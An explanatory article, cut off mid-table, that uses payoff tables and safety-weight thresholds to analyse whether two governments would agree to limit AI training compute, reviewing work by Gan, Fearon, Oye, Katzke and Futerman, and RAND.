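# Game-theoretic models of bargaining between governments over AI safety regulation

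## How a payoff table represents two negotiating governments

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists used it during the Cold War to analyse arms races and nuclear deterrence, and over roughly the past decade a smaller group of researchers has applied it to artificial intelligence. They usually ask whether two governments, most often those of the United States and China, would each find it worthwhile to hold back powerful AI systems for safety when the other might not. A government that restrains its own companies may lose ground to a rival that does not. If neither government restrains its companies, both face a higher risk of misuse or a serious accident.

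Rivals have settled questions of this kind before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) cites the American and Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and notes that both relied on terms the parties could check. There is much less precedent for AI. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), intergovernmental proposals to control computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation.

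### What governments negotiate over

Computing power, or compute, is the most common subject of the proposals. Training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software. A compute limit caps the computing power that anyone may use to train or run models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a cap. The parties set a threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and verify everything above it. They can state the threshold as a total number of calculations or as a calculation speed.

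The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips abroad in October 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that the policy depends heavily on other producers, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. It also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which nonmembers would lose access to the most advanced chips. This would give even a government with little interest in safety a reason to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a shared list of countries subject to export controls and a register of who owns which chips and where, though it notes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later changes its mind.

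Model access means permission for another country's firms, regulators or researchers to use, inspect or obtain an AI model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines model access with a compute limit. It bans training above set thresholds, gives the treaty's monitors supervised access to data, and lets them ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Finally, testing and reporting duties oblige developers to check a model for dangerous abilities before release and to tell a regulator what they found. For these duties, governments start from what companies already do. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models.

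An agreement on any of these subjects needs rules, an institution to run them and technical means of checking compliance. A payoff table represents only the decision whether to follow the rules, and includes everything else only through its effect on the payoffs.

### Building the table

Take a single rule, a cap on training compute, and two governments, A and B. Each can limit its developers or not limit them. Most authors call limiting "restraint" or "cooperation" and not limiting "racing" or "defection". Two choices each make four possible outcomes, and each government ranks all four, giving 4 to the outcome it likes best and 1 to the outcome it likes least. These numbers are its payoffs. A payoff covers everything the government cares about, including military position, income and safety. (The share that comes from safety, the payoff weight, can vary, and the next section varies it.)

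Suppose A most prefers to be the only one without a limit, because it gains a lead while B's restraint keeps the overall danger down. That outcome is worth 4 to A. A mutual limit is worth 3, since A gives up the lead but both countries are safer. If neither limits, A keeps pace in a dangerous race, which is worth 2. The worst outcome for A, worth 1, is to limit alone while B pulls ahead. Suppose B ranks the outcomes the same way from its own side. In the table, A picks the row, B picks the column, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

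| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a bimatrix game, because it lays two grids of numbers, one for each player, over the same cells.

Solving the game means finding each government's best reply, the choice that gives it the most when the other's choice is fixed. If B limits, A gets 4 without a limit and 3 with one (the first numbers in the left column). If B does not limit, A gets 2 without a limit and 1 with one (the first numbers in the right column). Not limiting is therefore A's best reply to both of B's choices, which makes it a dominant strategy. B's payoffs mirror A's, so not limiting is dominant for B as well.

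A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. One can find it by testing each cell of the table. If both governments limit, A can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by stopping, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If only one limits, it can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by stopping. If neither limits, a government that starts limiting alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, so neither has a reason to start. The only equilibrium therefore gives each government 2, although each would get 3 if both limited.

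If both governments instead come to believe that a lone unrestricted programme endangers its owner too, each will rank the mutual limit first and being the only one without a limit second.

| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A does not limit | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B limits, A's best reply is now to limit, since 4 beats 3. If B does not limit, A still prefers not to, since 2 beats 1. There is no longer a dominant strategy, and the table has two equilibria, in which either both limit or neither does. (Players can also choose at random, which adds a further equilibrium in some tables.) *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method only identifies which outcomes are stable given the incentives and does not predict what the other side will do.

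### The named games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs with four letters, which make tables easier to compare. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P is the punishment each gets when neither does, T is the temptation payoff for being the only one to defect, and S is the "sucker" payoff for being the only one to cooperate. In the first table above, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1.

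A government finds its best reply by comparing T with R if the other government limits, and P with S if it does not. Comparing R with P then shows whether a mutual limit would be better than no limits. Most of the games that analysts of AI regulation refer to differ only in how these three comparisons come out.

| Game | Each government's order, best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Neither limits |
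| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both limit, or neither does |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Exactly one limits |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Neither limits |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | Both limit |
| Battle of the sexes | Both use my rule > both use yours > each keeps its own > each takes the other's | Both use A's rule, or both use B's |

The first table above is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested it in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 scenarios for testing how AI models choose in such games, includes a version close to AI regulation. A defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or to accelerate.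 Accelerating while the rival keeps to the limits would bring a decisive advantage, and keeping to the limits while the rival accelerates would be by far the worst outcome. An arms race would leave both countries worse off than mutual limits, but a minister who reasons from this ranking alone will accelerate.

The second table is the stag hunt, in which a government wants to limit if it believes the other will. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A pause on the most advanced AI systems has this form if both governments fear losing control of such a system more than they value being first to build it. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust and report that several writers, including Katzke and Futerman, think the AI race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The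 disagreement is about whether T or R is larger.

The trust needed for cooperation in a stag hunt depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Let q be the probability A assigns to B limiting. With the numbers in the second table, limiting gives A an expected payoff of 4q + 1(1 − q) and not limiting gives 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should limit if q is above one half. If limiting alone were a disaster worth −3 instead of 1, the order of the four outcomes would stay the same, but A should limit only if q is above five sixths, so two governments that both want a pause can easily fail to reach one.

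Chicken takes its name from two drivers who steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose the world could probably survive one reckless training programme, but two at once, each cutting safety work to beat the other, would very likely end in disaster for both countries. Each government then wants to carry on while the other holds back, but would rather hold back itself if it is sure the other will carry on. The danger is that both carry on too long because each expects the other to hold back.

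Deadlock has the same stable outcome as the prisoner's dilemma, but for a different reason. If both governments see AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength and think the risks slight, a mutual cap would make both worse off. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the term more broadly, for any game in which at least one party prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. He also relays Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who observe conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. The warning applies to AI because a failed negotiation over compute looks the same from outside whether the parties could not trust each other or did not want a limit.

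In a harmony game, restraint is each government's dominant strategy. A duty on developers to report serious incidents to their home regulator may be an example, since a government that learns of failures early protects its own citizens whatever the other government does. A treaty requiring such reports would change little. Roussel and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the expected harm from a catastrophe is so great that neither state gains anything worthwhile by racing.

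In the battle of the sexes, both sides want a common rule but disagree about which one. For example, two governments might want a single test standard for AI models, so that developers need to pass only one set of tests to sell in both markets. Each would prefer its own standard, because its companies and laboratories already use it. Their only difficulty is choosing between the two. Once both have adopted the same standard, neither would gain by switching alone, so neither needs inspectors to stop the other from abandoning it.

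It is often hard to tell which game a negotiation fits. Cobben and colleagues used an AI model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six games, and each risk fitted three games on average. The model was instructed to be generous about fit, so the figure probably exaggerates the ambiguity, but it is still a reason to be wary of inferring the game from the subject matter. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) criticized earlier work of this kind more sharply, writing that the theory gave no guidance on how to assign preferences, so most of the argument went into choosing them. Once an author has settled the order of the four payoffs, the result follows in a few lines, so readers should examine the reasons for that order.

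### From a game to a bargain

So far each government has chosen on its own. In a bargain, the two choose an outcome together, and in principle they can pick any cell of the table or an arrangement outside it. The disagreement point is what each government gets if the negotiations fail. Either government can walk away, so neither will sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than that.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the natural disagreement point is the race, which is worth 2 to each government. Both would do better under a mutual limit, which is worth 3 to each. An agreement under which only B limits would give B a payoff of 1, so B would refuse it unless A added something worth more than 1 to B, such as access to chips or models. In deadlock, both governments prefer the race to a mutual limit, so neither would agree to one.

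In other games the disagreement point is less obvious. If talks fail in chicken, the result might be a race, which is the worst outcome for both, or one side might give way, which suits the other very well. A government that expects its rival to give way will demand far more in negotiations than one that expects a race. Authors also define the disagreement point differently. Cobben and colleagues measure gains from each player's lowest payoff anywhere in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma that would be 1 for each government, a pair of payoffs that no combination of choices produces. Moving the disagreement point changes which deals look acceptable and how the gains seem to divide.

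A real compute limit also comes in many versions. The cap can be higher or lower, it can start this year or in three years, and inspection can be light or intrusive. Fearon reserves the term "bargaining problem" for a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. No two-by-two game represents that well, he argues, though chicken and the battle of the sexes come closest. (The Nash bargaining solution, which picks one deal by multiplying the two sides' gains, comes up later with offers of technology.)

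In the prisoner's dilemma, a mutual limit is the better outcome for both governments, but after signing, each would still do better by breaking it. Courts can enforce contracts within a country, but states have no such authority above them and, as Oye writes, "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises." Something else has to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose the agreement provides for inspections and sanctions that would take 2 points from a government that broke the limit alone. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, the temptation payoff falls from 4 to 2.

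| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A does not limit | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Limiting is now the best reply to limiting, so the treaty can hold. But racing is still the best reply to racing, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in the right-hand column, so the race is stable too. Enforcement has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the governments still need enough confidence in each other to start cooperating. Gan reaches a similar result in a much fuller model of an AI pause, where monitoring can make cooperation sustainable but mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

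Fearon argues that in almost every attempt at international cooperation, the parties first bargain over which deal to make and then face the problem of enforcing it. He thinks scholars confused the two problems when they used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which models enforcement, as a model of bargaining. A government may stay out of an AI treaty because it expects cheating or because it is holding out for a better cap. Tougher inspection addresses only the expectation of cheating.

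### What the table assumes

A two-by-two table rests on four assumptions, and every case below relaxes at least one of them.

- There are two players, and each acts as a single mind. Roussel and colleagues defend the number by pointing out how few countries have the computing infrastructure and the talent to build the most advanced systems. Agreement generally gets harder as more players join, and chip controls already involve half a dozen governments. The single mind is harder to defend, since ministries, legislatures and companies within one country want different things.
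- Both players know all the payoffs, and the payoffs stay fixed. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook introduction for students of international relations, states the usual condition: each actor knows its own preferences and the other's. The prisoner's dilemma can do with less, because a government with a dominant strategy need only know its own ranking. In a stag hunt, a government that misjudges the other's ranking may race for no reason. Negotiators also have cause to bluff about the least they would accept. As for fixity, Oye lists military technology, economic ideas and the business cycle among the things that shift payoffs, and lobbying by AI companies is another.
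- The players choose simultaneously. They need not act at the same instant, so long as neither can see the other's choice before making its own. Order matters a great deal in chicken. A government that visibly and irrevocably refuses to limit leaves its rival to choose between its second-worst outcome and its worst, and the rival gives way.
- They play a single round. Real governments meet again, and a threat to abandon the limit next year if the other side breaks it this year can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both care enough about later years. Fearon found a cost to this. The longer a deal will last, the more its exact terms are worth, and so the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones before signing.

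## A compute limit under changing weights on safety

Governments that put different weights on safety may disagree about whether a mutual limit is better than being the only one without a limit. Varying that weight in an example with illustrative numbers can show which outcomes are stable at each value.

Governments A and B again choose whether to limit training compute, and each outcome gives them separate payoffs for safety and national advantage. The safety payoff is the same for both, because an accident with a powerful model could harm either country wherever it started. It is 10 if both governments limit compute, 0 if neither does, and k if only one does, where k is between 0 and 10. The advantage payoff depends on a government's position relative to its rival, so each gets 5 if they make the same choice. If only one limits compute, it gets 0 and the other gets 10.

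A government's payoff is a weighted average of the two scores:

payoff = w × safety + (1 − w) × advantage

The payoff weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.3, safety has 30 per cent of the weight and advantage has 70 per cent. The table gives A's payoff in each outcome, labelled with the usual letters.

| Outcome | Safety | Advantage | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit (R) | 10 | 5 | 5 + 5w |
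| Only B limits (T) | k | 10 | 10 − (10 − k)w |
| Only A limits (S) | k | 0 | kw |
| Neither limits (P) | 0 | 5 | 5 − 5w |

### Where the best replies change

Limiting compute lowers A's advantage by five points whatever B does, from 10 to 5 if B limits and from 5 to 0 if B does not. After weighting, this loss is 5(1 − w) either way. The safety A gains, however, depends on B. If B limits, A's limit raises safety from k to 10, which is worth (10 − k)w. If B does not, A's limit raises safety from 0 to k, which is worth kw.

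Limiting is therefore the best reply to a government that limits when (10 − k)w is at least 5(1 − w), which rearranges to

w ≥ 5/(15 − k)

and it is the best reply to a government that does not limit when kw is at least 5(1 − w), or

w ≥ 5/(5 + k)

Suppose k is 4, so one country's cap provides less than half the safety of caps in both. The thresholds are then 5/11 (0.455) and 5/9 (0.556). For now, both governments place the same weight on safety. Three example weights, one below both thresholds, one between them and one above both, give three different games.

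| w = 0.3 | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 6.5, 6.5 | 1.2, 8.2 |
| A does not limit | 8.2, 1.2 | 3.5, 3.5 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. A government gains 1.7 by dropping its limit if the other keeps one, and 2.3 if the other has none, so both drop their limits and get 3.5 each instead of the 6.5 each would get if both kept them.

| w = 0.5 | B limits | B does not limit |
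|---|---|---|
| A limits | 7.5, 7.5 | 2, 7 |
| A does not limit | 7, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

At w = 0.5 the game is a stag hunt. Limiting is now the best reply to limiting, but racing is still the best reply to racing, each by half a point.

| w = 0.6 | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 8, 8 | 2.4, 6.4 |
| A does not limit | 6.4, 2.4 | 2, 2 |

At w = 0.6 each government limits compute regardless of what the other does. As far as stability is concerned, this is a harmony game, although T is still larger than S and the textbook ranking puts S above T.

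*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) attributes defection in chicken to greed, since each player would like to exploit a cooperative partner, and defection in the stag hunt to fear that the partner will not cooperate. A prisoner's dilemma contains both. In these terms, with k = 4, greed stops being a reason to race once w passes the first threshold, 0.455, and fear stops being one at the second, 0.556.

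A payoff that leaves out safety can never cross either threshold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies whose security equals their own AI capability minus a positive multiple of the rival's. Slowing down can only lower an economy's own security, so both race however large the multiple is. In effect, the model fixes w at 0. Its justification is that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) is further off. Some governments may think this way, but the race follows from the choice of payoff, and the algebra adds little.

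The constructed example is biased towards agreement. Each government gets 5 points of advantage whether both race or both limit, so the mutual limit is better by 10w and deadlock cannot arise at any weight above zero. A finance ministry would object that a cap also gives up economic growth. Suppose a mutual race gives each country 8 points of advantage instead of 5. With k = 4, both then prefer the race to a mutual limit whenever w is below 3/13, or 0.231, and the second threshold rises from 0.556 to 0.667.

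An earlier model of competing AI developers, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), has a zone of this kind. Developers who skip precautions move s times as fast, but with some probability a disaster destroys their gains. In a short race, skipping precautions is better for everyone if that probability is below 1 − 1/s, which is one third when s is 1.5. Safe development prevails without regulation only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.778 for the same s. Between these thresholds, the model supports regulation to enforce safety, because all the developers would do better with precautions but competition favours those who skip them.

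### What one country's restraint buys alone

If k is 7 instead, a single limit delivers most of the available safety, and the order of the thresholds reverses. Limiting becomes the best reply to a racing rival at w = 5/12 (0.417), but to a limiting rival only at w = 5/8 (0.625). Between these values, the game is chicken. At w = 0.5, for example, a government gets 8.5 for being the only one without a limit, 7.5 for a mutual limit, 3.5 for limiting alone and 2.5 for a race.

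The dividing line is at k = 5 because the first cap adds k to safety, the second adds 10 − k, and a government gives up the same amount for either. If k is below 5, the second cap adds more safety than the first, so A has more reason to limit when B does. If k is above 5, the second cap adds less, so A has less reason to limit when B does. At exactly 5, the thresholds coincide and there is no middle zone.

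| k | Best reply to a limiter from | Best reply to a non-limiter from | Game in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w = 0.333 | w = 1 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | w = 0.455 | w = 0.556 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.5 | None |
| 7 | w = 0.625 | w = 0.417 | Chicken |
| 10 | w = 1 | w = 0.333 | Chicken |

Economists make the same distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. Contributions can be substitutes, so that one person's makes another's less necessary, or complements. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* gives the weakest-link good as a prominent example of complements, since the lowest contribution determines how much everyone gets. A compute limit is like this, with k = 0, if a single uncapped programme could cause the whole catastrophe. The best-shot good is the opposite extreme, since only the largest contribution counts. It would correspond to k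 = 10, which might hold if the danger came entirely from two programmes cutting corners to beat each other, so that either could remove it by stepping back.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theoretical prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Their experiments, in which players contributed in sequence, strongly confirmed it.

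Where AI falls on this scale is uncertain. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, in effect sets k to 0. It assumes that the first superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) settles the outcome for everyone, so a catastrophe is as likely with one builder as with two. Its author adds in the comments that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, pausing could be the only equilibrium across a range of high probabilities. A government that held back alone would then remove one of two sources of danger, so k would be above 0.

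The nearest thing to an estimate comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models companies rather than governments. Competing laboratories divide their resources between research, safety and customers. In the baseline race, they spend half on research and the risk is 75 per cent. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the share that a common rule would set for all of them, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The risk then falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

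That would make k about 2.7 in the constructed example, with thresholds of 0.407 and 0.649 and a wide stag hunt in between. The comparison is loose. One of two governments would control more of the field than a laboratory with several rivals does, which suggests a higher k for governments. But the 27 per cent includes the rivals' own slowdown, whereas k is defined with the other side's choice held fixed.

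### How sure a government must be of the other

How much A must trust B in a stag hunt now depends on w. Let q again be the probability A gives to B limiting. With k = 4 and w = 0.5, limiting has an expected payoff of 7.5q + 2(1 − q) and racing has 7q + 2.5(1 − q). Limiting is at least as good when 0.5q ≥ 0.5(1 − q), so A should limit only if q is at least one half.

For any symmetric stag hunt, the required probability is

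(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The numerator is what a government loses by limiting alone instead of racing when the other races. The second part of the denominator is what it gains by joining a limit instead of exploiting it. With k = 4 the expression simplifies to (5 − 9w)/2w, which is 0.93 at w = 0.46, 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.13 at w = 0.54. The same two equilibria exist throughout this range, but the confidence A needs that B will limit falls from near certainty at the lower end to very little at the upper end.

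A government with no idea whether the other will limit compute might assign a probability of one half to each choice. A's limit then has an equal chance of adding k or 10 − k to safety. The average is 5 whatever the value of k, so A should limit if w is at least one half.

The required probability can be high even when mutual cooperation has a good outcome. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) uses a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 10, defecting pays 8 whatever the other player does, and cooperating alone pays nothing. Players should cooperate only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too. Mutual cooperation is "payoff dominant" because it pays more, while mutual defection is "risk dominant" because neither player can be exploited.

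In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would also risk a war started to stop the leader, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power at home. Because of these dangers, they consider the race a stag hunt. They add that the wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, the less sure each state must be of the other's cooperation before cooperating itself. They think this gap is enormous, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

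The formula only partly supports this. It does not contain R − P, the gap between the equilibria. A larger R lowers the required probability if T stays the same, and so does a smaller P if S stays the same. But a decisive military advantage for the rival also makes it much worse to be the only state that held back. This lowers S, which raises the required probability. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case for a state.

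One of their own illustrations is demanding in this way. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. On those numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. That threshold would be lower if the illustration included the dangers of war and concentrated power, but the illustration gives no reason to think that loose verification is enough.

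(The table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* does not fit its text. It gives 2 to a lone cooperator and 0 to a lone defector, which would make cooperation dominant. With those two numbers swapped, the game is a stag hunt and the required probability is one ninth.)

The LessWrong post leaves a similar gap. It compares the value of winning the race with the harm of "doom", and finds that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the probability of doom passes a crossover point. The crossover is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post argues that an agreement not to build is feasible above that point. Just above it, though, each side would need to be almost certain that the other would comply. If doom has a probability of 20 per cent and is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing the race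 is as bad as winning is good, each side would need to believe that the other was at least 44 per cent likely to comply.

The post also correctly points out that the crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, which answers people who think that fear of losing to China makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of losing does not remove the cooperative equilibrium, but it makes it harder to reach. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required probability in the same example rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

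In chicken, by contrast, the more confident A is that B will limit, the less reason A has to limit. With k = 7 and w = 0.5, A should limit only if it thinks the probability that B will limit is *at most* one half, so a convincing promise of restraint from B would be a reason for A to race.

### Governments with different weights

Two governments may weigh safety differently. In this example, k is again 4, A's weight on safety is 0.6, and B's is 0.3.

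| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 8, 6.5 | 2.4, 8.2 |
| A does not limit | 6.4, 1.2 | 2, 3.5 |

Limiting is dominant for A and racing is dominant for B, so A limits alone. A gets 2.4 and B gets 8.2, while mutual limits would give A 8 and B 6.5. Because B would lose by joining, A would have to offer it something in return, such as access to technology. A also cannot credibly threaten to race unless B joins, because carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff from 2.4 to 2.

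Other pairs of weights lead to other outcomes.

| k = 4 | B's weight 0.3 | B's weight 0.5 | B's weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight 0.3 | Neither limits | Neither limits | Only B limits |
| A's weight 0.5 | Neither limits | Both limit, or neither does | Both limit |
| A's weight 0.6 | Only A limits | Both limit | Both limit |

A government with a weight of 0.6 on safety will limit compute whatever the other does, and a government with a weight of 0.5 will also limit compute if it knows this. Katzke and Futerman describe the same mechanism in commitment devices, which change one player's payoffs until cooperating is its best choice whatever happens. They doubt that any realistic commitment could do this when a state thinks its survival is at stake. A weight of 0.6 would have the same effect without a device, because the government's own priorities would make limiting compute its best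 choice.

In the left-hand column, where B's weight on safety is 0.3, persuading A to care more about safety eventually leads A to limit compute alone. The safety score then rises from 0 to 4 for both countries, and B also benefits by gaining a lead. A campaign that reaches only one of the two governments may therefore achieve less than half of what a treaty would.

### How much rests on the numbers

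The equilibria in this example change abruptly as w rises. They stay the same from 0.1 to 0.45. A mutual limit becomes stable between 0.45 and 0.46, and the race stops being stable a little above 0.55. Real decisions may not have such sharp thresholds.

Richer models still have boundaries between the conditions in which slowing down is an equilibrium and those in which racing is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

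*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 online participants played companies in a race, in pairs. In each round they chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe brought more money and faster progress, and the winner took a prize of 100. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. This risk fell in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Safe.

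Their payoffs allow a rough test of the threshold method. A race lasted nine rounds on average. If players had to play either Safe or Unsafe in every round, two Safe players would get 59 each, and an Unsafe player facing a Safe one would get 121.6 times the chance of avoiding a setback. Comparing all four outcomes shows that only Unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below 0.515, both patterns are stable up to 0.921, and only Safe play is stable above that. The groups at 0.6 and 0.9 were therefore both in a stag hunt, and Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often they chose Unsafe. This fits the idea that behaviour changes at thresholds.

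This result does not fit the belief calculation. The confidence needed to play Safe falls from 68 per cent at a risk of 0.6 to 3 per cent at 0.9, so players who reasoned that way should have been much more cautious in the second group. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. These last two findings are exploratory, and the players risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. Still, they suggest that a government's estimate of the danger may affect its choices less than its rival's latest move does.

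A more basic objection is that the payoffs are arbitrary. Part of the answer is that many changes to them don't affect the equilibria. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) sets out which ones. One can multiply all of A's payoffs by a positive number, or add the same amount to everything A could get if B limits, so nobody has to decide whether a point to A is worth as much as a point to B. The equilibria in which neither side randomises depend only on how each player ranks its own payoffs, though the required probability also depends on their sizes.

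The weight itself is harder to defend. Nobody has measured w for any government, and w has no meaning until someone fixes the two scales. If a mutual limit scored 20 for safety instead of 10, and a lone limit 8 instead of 4, the thresholds would fall from 0.455 and 0.556 to 0.294 and 0.385, although nothing about the governments had changed. One could instead hope to learn how much of a lead a government would give up for a given reduction in risk.

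*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, has the same difficulty. It calculates each actor's payoffs by multiplying the benefits and harms the actor expects from AI by their perceived probabilities. It uses invented numbers to show how the resulting game can be a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken or a stag hunt. It concedes that even the actors could probably not quantify these perceptions, but argues that imperfect estimates are still worth making.

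The essay's stag hunt also shows why the comparisons are worth checking. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting, and B's payoffs have the same pattern. Cooperation is dominant for both, so the game is a harmony game rather than a stag hunt. An adviser who relied on the stag hunt label would work on reassurance that neither side needed.

A better reason to use the method is that a threshold shows which facts matter even when the numbers are uncertain. With k = 4, an analyst who is confident that w is below 0.4 or above 0.6 does not need a more precise figure. Precision matters between those values, where lobbying that moved w from 0.5 to 0.44 would remove the cooperative equilibrium. Whether k is above or below 5 also matters, because it determines whether reassuring the other government encourages it to show restraint or to free-ride. Engineers and risk analysts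 can study that question without knowing a government's priorities.

The LessWrong post compares its crossover with public estimates of the probability of doom, without trying to establish the true probability. It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both given figures of 10 per cent or more, which is enough for a stag hunt if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. However, governments sign treaties, so their estimates, rather than those of company heads, would decide a negotiation over compute.

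## RAND's models of the United States and China choosing how fast to build AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, compare what a country gains by building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first with the harm a rushed effort would do to everyone. They use this comparison instead of a weight on safety. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance.

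The model has two identical countries, with the United States and China as the obvious examples. Each chooses a speed without seeing the other's choice. On the baseline path a country gives risk its normal attention, and on the accelerated path it goes faster by spending less on reducing risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can steer their companies in this, and that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. Four numbers determine the payoffs. (A and B are now payoffs rather than governments.)

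- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first, including what it gains by using it.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path still comes first when the other accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It stands for misuse of AGI to make new weapons, loss of control over the system, or conflict between great powers.

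A country's expected payoff is the average of A and B, weighted by its chance of coming first, minus c if either country accelerates. The table gives the American payoffs, and China's mirror them.

| Outcome | Chance that the US comes first | Expected payoff to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 0.5 | (A + B)/2 |
| Only China accelerates | x | B + x(A − B) − c |
| Only the US accelerates | 1 − x | A − x(A − B) − c |
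| Both accelerate | 0.5 | (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose China stays on the baseline path. The United States gets (A + B)/2 by doing the same and A − x(A − B) − c by accelerating. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays more when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the value of a head start. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the head start is worth more than c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is worth less.

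If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the head start is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so the game changes when c exceeds 2.

| Outcome for the United States | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both baseline (R) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only China accelerates (S) | 4 − c | 3 | 1 |
| Only the US accelerates (T) | 8 − c | 7 | 5 |
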